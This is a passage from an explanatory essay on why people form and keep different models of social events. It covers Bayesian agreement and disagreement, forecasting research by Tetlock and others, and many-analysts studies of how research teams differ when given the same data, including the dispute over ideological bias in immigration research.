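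Naive realism is especially misleading when people have different models, because the usual remedy, sharing information, makes things worse. Take the banker and the trade unionist after the crash. The banker sees a panic, which feels to him like what happened rather than a model. When the unionist calls it a late correction of inflated prices, the banker charitably supposes that he hasn't seen the failed bank's accounts, and sends them to him. The unionist reads them and isn't persuaded, since they fit his explanation too. The banker can no longer blame ignorance for the disagreement. As far as he can see, the unionist must be stupid or biased, and since he is plainly not stupid, the banker concludes that he is biased.

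The unionist reasons in the same way about the banker. Each can also point to the other's motive, because people who run banks are more comfortable blaming a panic, and people who have complained about inflated prices for years are more comfortable blaming those prices. Each exchange of documents then gives them another reason to suspect each other.

The suspicion is sometimes correct, as it probably was about the people who picked the emptier photograph, but failure to agree doesn't prove it. A fairer test is to change who benefits and keep the events the same, as Kahan and colleagues did with their video. Someone could describe to the banker a similar crash in which a pension fund run by a trade union failed, and ask him what caused it. If he still blames panic, he probably believes his model. If he now blames reckless investment, and can point to nothing in the accounts that justifies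 the change, the unionist had reason to suspect him.

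## When experience corrects a model and when it does not

The fourth premise is that experience seldom corrects a wrong model of a social process, because the feedback is too weak. If so, time probably won't settle the argument between the banker and the trade unionist, though they may hope it will. With stronger feedback, later events should surprise the one with the wrong model of the crash more often than the other, and he should eventually change his mind.

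### When shared evidence brings people together

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same stream of events and revise their expectations by Bayes' rule. Even if they start with very different expectations, their forecasts of everything still to come will almost certainly converge as the record grows, provided that neither treats as impossible anything the other thinks might happen, including any long-run pattern. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem step by step. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, states the condition informally, saying that the two must be rational and "not too opinionated".

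Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast read the same 100 reports on a new policy, 60 of them favourable. Both expect 60 per cent of reports to be favourable if the policy works and 40 per cent if it does not. Each favourable report multiplies the odds that the policy works by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The 40 unfavourable reports cancel 40 of the favourable ones, and the remaining 20 multiply the odds by about 3,300 (1.5 to the power of 20). The sceptic, who began at 99 to 1 against the policy, is now at about 34 to 1 in favour, a probability of 97 per cent. The enthusiast, who began at 99 to 1 in favour, is now even surer, but the gap between them has narrowed from 98 percentage points to less than three.

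### One hundred reports, read two ways

That worked because the sceptic and the enthusiast agreed about what the reports meant. Two other observers might start from even odds but disagree about how generous the people who write such reports are.

| | Observer 1 | Observer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable reports expected if the policy works | 60% | 80% |
| Favourable reports expected if it does not | 40% | 60% |
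| Effect of one favourable report on the odds that it works | × 1.5 | × 1.33 |
| Effect of one unfavourable report | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 2 |
| Effect of 60 favourable reports | × 37 billion | × 31 million |
| Effect of 40 unfavourable reports | ÷ 11 million | ÷ 1.1 trillion |
| Final odds | About 3,300 to 1 that it works | About 35,000 to 1 that it does not |

Unlike the two investors who read one company's report, these observers agree about which reports are good news. They differ only about how many favourable reports a failed policy would get, and this is enough to make each almost certain that the other is wrong. Another 100 reports with the same proportion of favourable ones would square each observer's odds.

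This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees agreement only about future observations. Both observers now expect about 60 per cent of future reports to be favourable, the first because he thinks the policy works and the second because he thinks it doesn't. Neither observes whether the policy works, and on that question they do not meet the theorem's condition, because the first has ruled out that a failed policy could produce 60 per cent favourable reports, while the second expects a failed policy to produce that share.

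The record also gives neither of them a reason to doubt himself, because each predicted the 60 favourable reports it contains. If there had been 70, both would have been ten points out and might have questioned their assumptions. To settle the matter, they would need reports on policies whose effects somebody had measured in another way, for example by introducing the policies in towns chosen at random.

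### How much doubt it takes to prevent agreement

Real people are less rigid than these two observers. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) describes a university president deciding whether to promote a candidate. She has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there would impress her more than three, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

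Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people who can doubt their assumptions in this way may not end up close together, even if their doubts are small. In one of their examples, each observer is nearly sure how often reports are right but allows a tiny chance that they are worthless. Suppose the first expects reports to be right 70 per cent of the time and the second 71, each within a very narrow margin. If the share of favourable reports settles at 70 per cent, the first becomes almost certain that the policy works. The second considered that share so unlikely, whether or not the policy worked, that he decides the reports are worthless and keeps his original estimate. If the two began by giving the policy a one-third and a two-thirds probability of working, they will stay at least about a third apart however many reports they read.

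In every standard model where two people would come to agree, a vanishingly small doubt about what the evidence means can be enough to keep them in substantial disagreement forever. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that only some kinds of doubt can prevent agreement. Observers still come to agree if they think large departures from what they expect are extremely unlikely, as under a bell curve, but may not if they think such departures are somewhat more likely. Even observers who eventually disagree can hold nearly the same beliefs for long periods first. In a dispute that lasts decades, tiny doubts may therefore matter less than a plain disagreement about what the reports mean, like the one in the table.

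### Fires, sick infants, shares and elections

People also learn from experience without calculating odds, and psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust the intuitions they form. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions after considering a single option, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

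| Who judges | Are there reliable signs? | What feedback do they get? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders | Yes, a building often gives some warning before it collapses | Quick: it stands or falls |
| Nurses of newborn babies | Yes, infection causes subtle early changes | Quick: a blood test confirms it or does not |
| Stock pickers | Hardly any, since the price already reflects public information | Quick but mostly noise |
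| Pundits making long-range political forecasts | Hardly any | Late, rare and open to argument |

Researchers studied nurses who could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but when the researchers took them through particular cases, they identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs in adults. Prompt feedback is not enough for this kind of learning. Stock pickers see prices every day but have hardly any reliable signs to learn.

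The same person can meet the conditions for one task and not for another. Kahneman and Klein point out that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell more of its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. How sure she feels is no guide to whether she has the skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he had a powerful sense of knowing how each would turn out. He still had it after figures from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless.

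### Tetlock's political experts

Kahneman and Klein based their view of political forecasting largely on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a study that ran for almost two decades. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as economic growth, wars and whether multi-ethnic states would hold together. The experts gave probabilities, so he could compare their accuracy with that of much simpler methods.

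Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, summarise the results. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Political leanings, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference, but style of thinking mattered. Experts who applied one big idea to everything, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than random guessing and were the most likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. Those who drew on many ideas and often changed direction, whom he called foxes, did better than guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule.

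These results don't show that experts know nothing, though many people took them that way. As Collins stresses in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, other people do worse. Researchers also tend to leave out questions with obvious answers, so experts can know a lot and still score near chance on the rest. And the experts had little incentive to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity. Still, the study supports the premise on one important point. Even after years of watching politics, specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. If experience had been correcting their models, they should have had a clearer advantage.

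### Forecasts of social change in the pandemic

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, put a similar question to people who study society professionally. In its first tournament, 86 teams of social, behavioural and data scientists predicted monthly American figures for the year from May 2020. Teams chose from twelve measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and racial bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data, as did 802 members of the public who made their own forecasts.

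The scientists were clearly more accurate than the public on four measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of the stereotype that links careers with men. They were no better on the other eight. The organisers also compared the scientists' forecasts with those from three mechanical methods, which used the average of past figures, a straight trend line, or random steps from the latest figure. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures. In a second tournament, in which 120 teams forecast the six months from November 2020, the scientists clearly beat all three on five measures.

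The second tournament also tested whether feedback helped. The organisers showed the original teams how their first six months of forecasts compared with the actual figures and let them revise the rest. The revised forecasts were more accurate, but 34 new teams, who had no earlier mistakes to learn from, did just as well. The improvement apparently came from having six more months of pandemic data, and seeing their own errors gave the original teams no measurable benefit. One round of feedback is very little, though, and teams with experience of earlier forecasting tournaments did somewhat better. Teams whose members had published on the subject also did better, but more confident teams were no more accurate than others.

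The first year of a pandemic was a hard time to make forecasts, and a poor forecast does not prove that a model is wrong. Geologists understand a lot about earthquakes but cannot say when the next one will happen. Many social scientists study individuals in laboratories and make no claims about national trends. But if a model forecasts no better than a trend line, later events will do little to confirm or refute it, and people can keep believing it in good faith.

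### Why feedback on social processes is weak

One reason experience may fail to correct a model is that there are too few cases. Suppose one model of elections gives the incumbent a 60 per cent chance in a certain kind of contest and another gives 40. Each result then shifts the odds between the models by a factor of 1.5, as each report did for the first observer. To move from even odds to 20 to 1, one model must have favoured the actual winner eight more times than the other. Even if one of them is exactly right, its lead will grow by only about one result every five elections, so this takes 40 elections on average. For American presidential contests that is 160 years, during which the country itself would change greatly.

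Results also come late. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Some looked 25 years ahead, so nobody could score the last of these until 2022, and a few questions about nuclear war will stay open until 2097. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, points out that long-range forecasts are often too vague to check, and that governments may stop collecting the relevant figures before the forecasts can be checked. Delay also lets a mistaken forecaster claim that the event is still coming.

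Another difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a government rescues a bank and no crash follows, the rescue may have prevented a crash, or there may never have been a crash to prevent. A minister who believes in rescues will count this as a success either way. Forecasters likewise defend failed predictions by saying that the event almost happened, and sometimes they have a point. When Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues rescored forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage over other forecasters grew. When they imagined a nuclear war instead, that advantage vanished. Which group looks wiser therefore depends partly on which of several possible histories happened.

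### Models that change what they describe

Doctors and fire commanders can usually assume that their opinion of an infection or a fire will not affect it. Kahneman and Klein describe an exception, an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting people, so the more he practised, the more reason he seemed to have to trust his judgement.

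Such cases are common in social processes, because the people in them hold models too. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A depositor who got her money out early will remember that the rumour was right. The police officers who treat a mixed crowd as a single dangerous mass are in much the same position as the physician.

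People's responses to a model can also make its predictions wrong. If a health ministry warns of an epidemic and people stay at home, there may be far fewer cases than forecast, and critics will then say that the ministry exaggerated. The economist Robert Lucas made this point more generally in 1976. An economist may find that unemployment has tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers will come to expect higher prices and take them into account when they set wages. The old relation may then break down, making the economist's model a poor guide to policy even though it described the past correctly.

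Sometimes a model fits better because people use it, but the fit may not last. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed from those given by a new formula, the Black–Scholes model. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that the fit later became very close, partly because traders carried sheets of prices calculated from the formula and traded on them. After the stock market crash of October 1987, the fit worsened. An observer in 1986 would have had years of strong evidence for the model, some of it produced by traders' use of the model.

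This problem can sometimes be avoided. A forecaster's predictions cannot influence the outcome if she keeps them secret, and a ministry that understands how people respond to warnings can include that response in its forecast. But observers who do not know that a model is affecting events will treat the results as evidence of the model's accuracy, even though the results partly reflect how many people believe it.

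### The social questions on which forecasters do improve

The best evidence against the fourth premise comes from a later project in which Tetlock also took part. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament for teams of forecasters. It scored them by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome, so a lower score was better and overconfidence could raise a score sharply. Someone who gave an event a 70 per cent chance got 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happened and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it did not.

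The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan at sea, and whether leaders in Russia and Zimbabwe would lose office. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. They were worded precisely so that everyone could see who had been right.

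Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86 per cent of daily forecasts, and did 60 per cent better than the average of untrained people working alone. The team assigned people to different conditions at random, so it could tell what had helped. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. Working in teams also helped. Each year the project put its best 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams. If they had merely been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but they did not. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters revised their estimates often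 and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

These results show that people can learn to forecast politics. It is less clear why they improved, because the experiments varied training and teamwork but did not isolate the effect of the scores.

The evidence on forecasts more than a year ahead is thinner and more mixed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers describe their samples as small and their measure of expertise as crude. Both subjects also change slowly, which is why the researchers chose them.

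A good score does not show that a forecaster has the right model either. Suppose two people each give the president of Zimbabwe a 5 per cent chance of losing office within six months, one because she thinks the army is loyal and the other because he thinks the opposition is divided. If the president stays in office, they get the same good score. They may both have learned how rarely presidents lose office, without learning anything about what keeps this one in power. The two observers of the policy would also get the same score, since they made identical forecasts of the next report.

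Forecasting scores can distinguish rival models only if the models predict different answers. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues suggest that opposing camps should agree beforehand on questions to which they expect different answers, and stake their reputations on the results. The banker and the trade unionist could try this with the next crash. If it is a panic, emergency loans from the central bank should calm investors and bring share prices most of the way back within a year. If it is a correction of inflated prices, the loans should keep banks open but leave share prices low. They would have to write down their forecasts before the crash, when neither could know which answer would suit him.

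## How far research teams differ when given the same data

A many-analysts study gives several teams of researchers the same data and the same question, so any differences in their answers must come from what each team does with the data. Such a study can compare people's models right away, whereas the banker and the trade unionist would have to wait for the next crash to test their forecasts. The five groups who estimated the 2016 race in Florida from a single poll took part in a small version of such a study.

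*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early study of whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. The study produced 29 different statistical models, with estimates ranging from a modest effect in the opposite direction to a strong bias. Later studies have been larger, and in some of them researchers have also tried to explain why the estimates differ.

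### Standard and non-standard errors

A published estimate usually comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves out a second kind of uncertainty, because the estimate would also vary across teams analysing the same sample. They call this spread the non-standard error.

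Suppose a study of a job training scheme has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and different teams' estimates from the same data also have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources of error are unrelated, the total uncertainty in any one team's estimate is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). A sample four times as large would halve the standard error to 1.5 points, but the teams might still differ as much as before, in which case the total would fall only to about 3.4 points. Neither total includes bias that all the teams share, such as bias from a badly worded survey question.

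Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same six hypotheses about a financial market using the same data. According to CXO Advisory's *Science as Done by Humans*, the dataset covered 720 million trades over 17 years in EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts whose value follows the shares of 50 large eurozone companies. The 2021 draft, *Non-standard errors*, reports that the spread between teams' estimates was about as large as the standard errors. For the hypothesis about whether the market had become more efficient, CXO Advisory reports a spread of 1.6 times the standard error, even after an adjustment that limits the influence of extreme estimates. If the two sources of error are unrelated, the total uncertainty in that case is nearly twice a single team's standard error.

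The teams underestimated how much their results would differ. Researchers who expect colleagues to get roughly the same answer have little reason to warn readers that they might not. The spread in results shrank after teams received peer feedback, but it was only weakly related to the teams' merits, their peers' ratings of their work, or whether others could reproduce their results.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis about immigration

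Social scientists have argued for decades about whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. To test this, Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams, mostly sociologists and political scientists, and gave them an international survey covering 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The survey included six questions about whether government should provide support such as pensions, health care and help for the unemployed. The teams also received figures for immigrants' share of each country's population (the stock) and the net change in it (the flow).

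To discourage researchers from searching for a particular result, the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, and asked teams to submit their plans before running their models. Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study that had found no effect, which made everyone familiar with the data.

The 71 teams reported 1,253 estimates. A quarter of these (counting each team equally) showed immigration significantly reducing support, 17 per cent showed it significantly increasing support, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams' conclusions were also divided. Of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 said the data could not test it. There were more conclusions than teams because 16 teams answered separately for the stock and the flow of immigrants.

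Teams also drew different conclusions from similar numbers. The share of a team's estimates that statistically supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions. Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, which let each team decide what counted as support. Teams that "rejected" the hypothesis had usually found no clear effect, which is weaker than finding that there is no effect.

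Breznau and colleagues then read every team's work and listed 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. They tried to predict the estimates from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. Decisions about research design explained 2.6 per cent of the variance, and researchers' characteristics, such as expertise and prior beliefs, explained at most 1.2 per cent. After they also allowed for how the organisers had grouped the teams, 95.2 per cent remained unexplained. They still could not explain 82 per cent of the variance between teams' average results.

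The estimates were not random, since each one followed exactly from the data and a team's computer code. But a decision may matter only in combination with others. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million combinations, far more than 1,253 models can cover. Breznau and colleagues tested many pairs of decisions, but they had too few teams to include more than a handful at a time. In a later paper, Breznau and the economist George Borjas reported that, in a simulation of the possible choices, no single choice explained much of the variation, but combinations of choices did.

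### How large the differences were

A count of significant results can exaggerate disagreement. Two teams could both find a tiny effect, such as 0.02 and 0.03, with only one of the estimates being statistically significant. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) raised this objection to the immigration study in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*.

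Figures in Borjas and Breznau's paper imply that the middle 80 per cent of the estimates of immigration's effect on support for social policies fell within a band about an eighth of a standard deviation wide. If the band is roughly centred on zero, then in most models a large rise in immigration (one standard deviation) would move support by no more than about 0.06 standard deviations in either direction. An increase of that size would take a person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 52nd. Most teams could therefore have agreed that any effect was small.

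In *Reply to Mathur et al.*, the study's three principal investigators conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They also pointed out that small effects can be important, and that conclusions like the ones their teams drew often become the headline findings of published papers. The study is good evidence that one team's verdict on a hypothesis poorly predicts another team's. It is weaker evidence that competent researchers hold very different views of immigration's effects, although a few estimates were far from zero.

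### One hundred published claims

Organisers of these studies tend to choose questions on which they expect disagreement, so the results may show the worst cases. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to avoid this by taking 100 studies from a random sample of articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They picked one claim from each study and asked at least five researchers to test it independently with the original data. In total, 457 people produced 504 reanalyses.

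Of these reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found an effect in the opposite direction. More than half of the reanalysts confirmed the original claim in 80 of the 100 studies, and all of them did in 34. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74 per cent chance of confirming the claim, five out of five would have done so in only about 22 studies, so the disagreements were concentrated in some studies.

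The effect sizes agreed less closely than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues compared them using Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a *d* of 0.05 would be a height difference of about 3.5 millimetres, and 0.20 would be about 1.4 centimetres. Of the 396 reanalyses with comparable figures, 34 per cent came within 0.05 of the original effect and 57 per cent within 0.20. Every reanalysis came within 0.05 in only 5 of 95 studies.

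The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave them large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that didn't. But the effects would probably have shrunk somewhat even without bias, because the organisers chose claims that rested on a statistically significant result. When results are chosen for being large enough to be significant, other analyses of the same data are likely to give smaller ones.

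Other features of the design could have biased the figures in either direction. Aczel and colleagues dropped studies whose original results nobody could reproduce, which probably made the remaining studies look more robust than the literature as a whole. Reanalysts could also read the original article and may have followed its methods, which would increase agreement. But researchers have an incentive to report something new, which could have made them less likely to confirm the published claims.

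Larger samples did not bring the reanalyses closer to the original results, which is consistent with the disagreement coming from analysts' choices rather than from sampling. The type of study mattered more. Nearly half the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational data. An experimenter decides in advance who receives the treatment and what to measure, which leaves later analysts fewer choices than they have when working from whatever records the participants in a recession or a revolution left behind.

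### Vague questions and untidy data

Two teams may differ because they have answered different questions. A country can have many immigrants but few new arrivals, so a team that studies the total number of immigrants and a team that studies new arrivals may reach different conclusions and both be right. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made this objection to many-analysts research in 2021. They argued that if the organisers' question is vague, some of the spread in results comes from teams interpreting it differently, and that a precise question would reduce the spread.

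In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams do the same task three times, with fewer choices each time. The teams estimated how much DACA raised eligible people's chance of working full-time. DACA is an American programme that since 2012 has given some people who arrived illegally as children temporary protection from deportation and permission to work.

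In the first task, the organisers specified little beyond the question and the data source, a large government survey. In the second, they also specified which people counted as affected by the programme and which to compare them with. In the third, they provided an already cleaned dataset with those groups marked. The table gives the range of the middle half of the answers (its width is the interquartile range), with more weight on estimates that had smaller standard errors.

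| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of estimated effects (percentage points) | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Interquartile range | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle half of sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

The estimates varied more in the second task, even though its question was more precise. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. One team reported a sample of 12.6 million people, when following the instructions should have produced about 17,000. The spread fell below its original level only when every team received the same cleaned data, and that fall was not statistically significant.

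This weakens the objection that the question was vague, but doesn't rule it out, because teams that ignore or misread a precise question are still answering different questions. The second task also left teams with much smaller samples, so each estimate was less certain and probably more sensitive to small choices. Relative to sampling error, the teams' estimates did move closer together. If the estimates had followed a bell curve, the non-standard error would have been about three times the typical standard error in the first task, twice in the second, and equal to it in the third.

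The restrictions changed the typical answer as well as the spread. The median estimate rose from 2.6 points in the first task to 5.1 in the third. Part of the rise may have occurred because the organisers narrowed the age range, so the later tasks covered somewhat different people. The restrictions could also have introduced a shared bias, because if the organisers chose a poor comparison group, every team would have used it.

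The results also suggest that much of the spread comes from data preparation that readers rarely see. Before estimating anything, a team must decide how to handle missing answers, which records to leave out, and how to infer from a survey who would have qualified for the programme. A paper may cover these decisions in one sentence, even if it describes its statistical method over several pages.

Some of the spread must be simple error. In the third task, when every team had the same clean data, one team reported that the programme had cut the chance of full-time work by 81 percentage points. The organisers took these figures from a questionnaire and did not check them against the teams' code. In the immigration study, the organisers did check, and some teams had to change their results because of the mistakes they found. Such errors come from carelessness, so they are not evidence of whether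 honest researchers form different models.

### Why expertise explains so little

These studies give little support to the idea that well-trained teams produce similar estimates while novices' estimates vary more, as one might expect if the first premise is right about training. Huntington-Klein and colleagues found no effect of researchers' background or experience on the estimates. In the study of 100 claims, people who gave their statistical skill a high rating departed from the original results about as often as people who gave it a lower one, although few participants considered themselves beginners. Claims held up somewhat less well when peers rated the reanalyses high quality than when they rated them medium quality, but this may be chance.

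These findings are evidence against the idea that incompetence causes the spread. They count less clearly against the premise about training, because the studies measured how much training people had, and the premise is about what kind. Two economists with ten publications each may have learned to worry about different problems, one about missing data and the other about whether two groups are comparable, and a questionnaire that records their years of experience would not show this difference. The studies support the third premise, that the same evidence can fit more than one model, much better than they support any particular account of why people choose the models they do.

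### The dispute over researchers' politics

Analysts' political views are another possible cause. The 2022 immigration study found that they made no detectable difference, but *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment and came to the opposite conclusion. Before the teams analysed the data, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to sort 71 teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in between.

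The simple averages differ only slightly. Teams that favoured immigration estimated its average effect on support for social policies at 0.014, and teams that opposed it estimated −0.019. But when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Nearly all the increase came from adjusting for discipline.

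Adjusting for discipline can enlarge the gap between teams with different politics. Suppose that in every discipline, teams that favour immigration report effects 0.06 higher than teams that oppose it, but that sociologists' methods produce estimates 0.06 lower than political scientists' methods. If three quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists, and only one quarter of the anti-immigration teams are, the simple averages will differ by only 0.03, because the difference in methods offsets half the effect of politics. Comparing teams within the same discipline will recover the full 0.06.

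Borjas and Breznau also explain why the earlier study missed the link between teams' politics and their results. They think politics affects results through the statistical models that teams choose. The earlier study adjusted for those choices, in effect comparing only teams with similar models, which would hide that influence.

They traced the gap to five decisions: whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants, how to allow for differences between countries and years, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. They calculated that these decisions account for 68 per cent of the gap, but that figure is probably too high. They judged each combination of decisions by the average estimate it produced, and the 71 teams used 58 different combinations. When only one team used a combination, the average is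 that team's own result, so the decisions appear to explain the result perfectly.

Auspurg and Brüderl, the sociologists who had raised the problem of vague questions, challenged the claim about ideology in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but argued that these depend on a coding error. The adjustment for discipline gives each category of team its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline equals that team's average, so the team can't contribute to the estimated effect of politics. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively removed four teams with 80 estimates, all of which contradicted the claim. When they changed the coding to include the four teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also became indistinguishable from zero when they measured and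 weighted the estimates as the 2022 study had.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes critics of Borjas and Breznau, who think that a link which appears only after an adjustment needs a theoretical reason, and that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline would have hidden it. Borjas and Breznau did say that disciplines differ in both methods and politics. This explains why discipline might matter, but does less to explain why it would hide the link.

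| | Borjas and Breznau | Auspurg and Brüderl |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Adjusted gap of 0.085 (standard error 0.031) | Not significant once four teams are included |
| Other models tried | Significant in 88% of 883 models | Not significant in 81 of 84 models |
| Adjusting for discipline | Removes a distortion | Creates a link that the simple averages lack |

Both sides ran many alternative models, and their counts of significant results are almost opposite. Borjas and Breznau counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10 per cent of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. Auspurg and Brüderl apparently used 10 per cent as well, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Such counts depend on which models are included, and the two pairs varied different things. Borjas and Breznau recombined the choices they had already made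 in their paper, while Auspurg and Brüderl also changed the coding of disciplines and the weights, and averaged each team's estimates into one.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and said that nothing in the comment required a correction. They had already acknowledged that their sample was small and that the experiment had not been designed to test for ideology. A longer abstract of the reply adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which Borjas and Breznau take as a sign that the checkers may be biased. Auspurg and Brüderl might also pick studies that already look weak. Neither explanation bears on whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

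In *The new rule in economics*, Gelman noticed that a table in the reply marks results with a star if chance would produce them less than 20 per cent of the time, a threshold he had never seen. He thinks the pair should have just said their data were noisy. He doesn't think a result has to pass any threshold to count as evidence, as long as nobody selected it because it went in the direction they wanted.

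Neither side has changed its position. The finding about 71 teams is fragile because it depends on leaving out four of them, whether one calls the coding a mistake or a choice. Only nine teams opposed immigration, too few to reliably detect a modest effect or to rule one out. A more basic problem, raised in a reader's comment under the blog post, is that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. It is therefore unclear which answer a researcher who favours immigration would want to find.

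Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, politics explains little of the spread in the estimates. In their main model, ideology, discipline, skill, experience and team size together explain about 7 per cent of the variation. Most of the differences are between researchers who share an outlook. In the protest video study, by contrast, changing the demonstrators' cause was enough to change what viewers concluded, though the research teams, unlike the viewers, had submitted their plans in advance and had less at stake.

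### AI agents as analysts

The immigration researchers already had their own opinions, so any link between those opinions and their estimates could come from some other difference among them. An experimenter cannot randomly assign opinions to sociologists, but she can do something similar with AI agents, programs that write and run an analysis by themselves. Researchers began using such agents in many-analysts experiments in 2026. An experimenter can randomly instruct half the agents to start from the belief that immigration erodes support for social policies and half from the belief that it does not, then give them all the same data. With enough runs, random assignment makes it unlikely that any other difference between the two groups explains a gap in their average estimates.

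Such a gap would show that an assigned belief can alter an analysis, but the result might not apply to people. An agent may produce the answer its instructions seem to call for. A sociologist's view of immigration comes from years of reading and experience, and she may try hard to keep it out of her work. She also risks her reputation if colleagues find that she chose her model to suit her politics. The spread among agents may be misleading too, because copies of one AI system have all learned from the same material, while 73 research teams have had different teachers, worked with different data and made different mistakes.

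## How much to trust accounts that vary with the observer

Readers are sometimes right to trust none of several conflicting accounts, such as the conclusions 73 research teams drew from one survey. If two people give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so someone who has heard only one answer should be less sure of it. But accounts also vary because people describe different places or years, or ask different questions, and then they may all be true.

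For much of the twentieth century, an anthropologist would live in a community for some months and then write the only detailed account of it that outsiders could read. Occasionally a second anthropologist went to the same place and described it very differently. In two well-documented cases, Robert Redfield and Oscar Lewis gave conflicting accounts of Tepoztlán, a village in central Mexico, and Margaret Mead and Derek Freeman gave conflicting accounts of Samoa, in the South Pacific.

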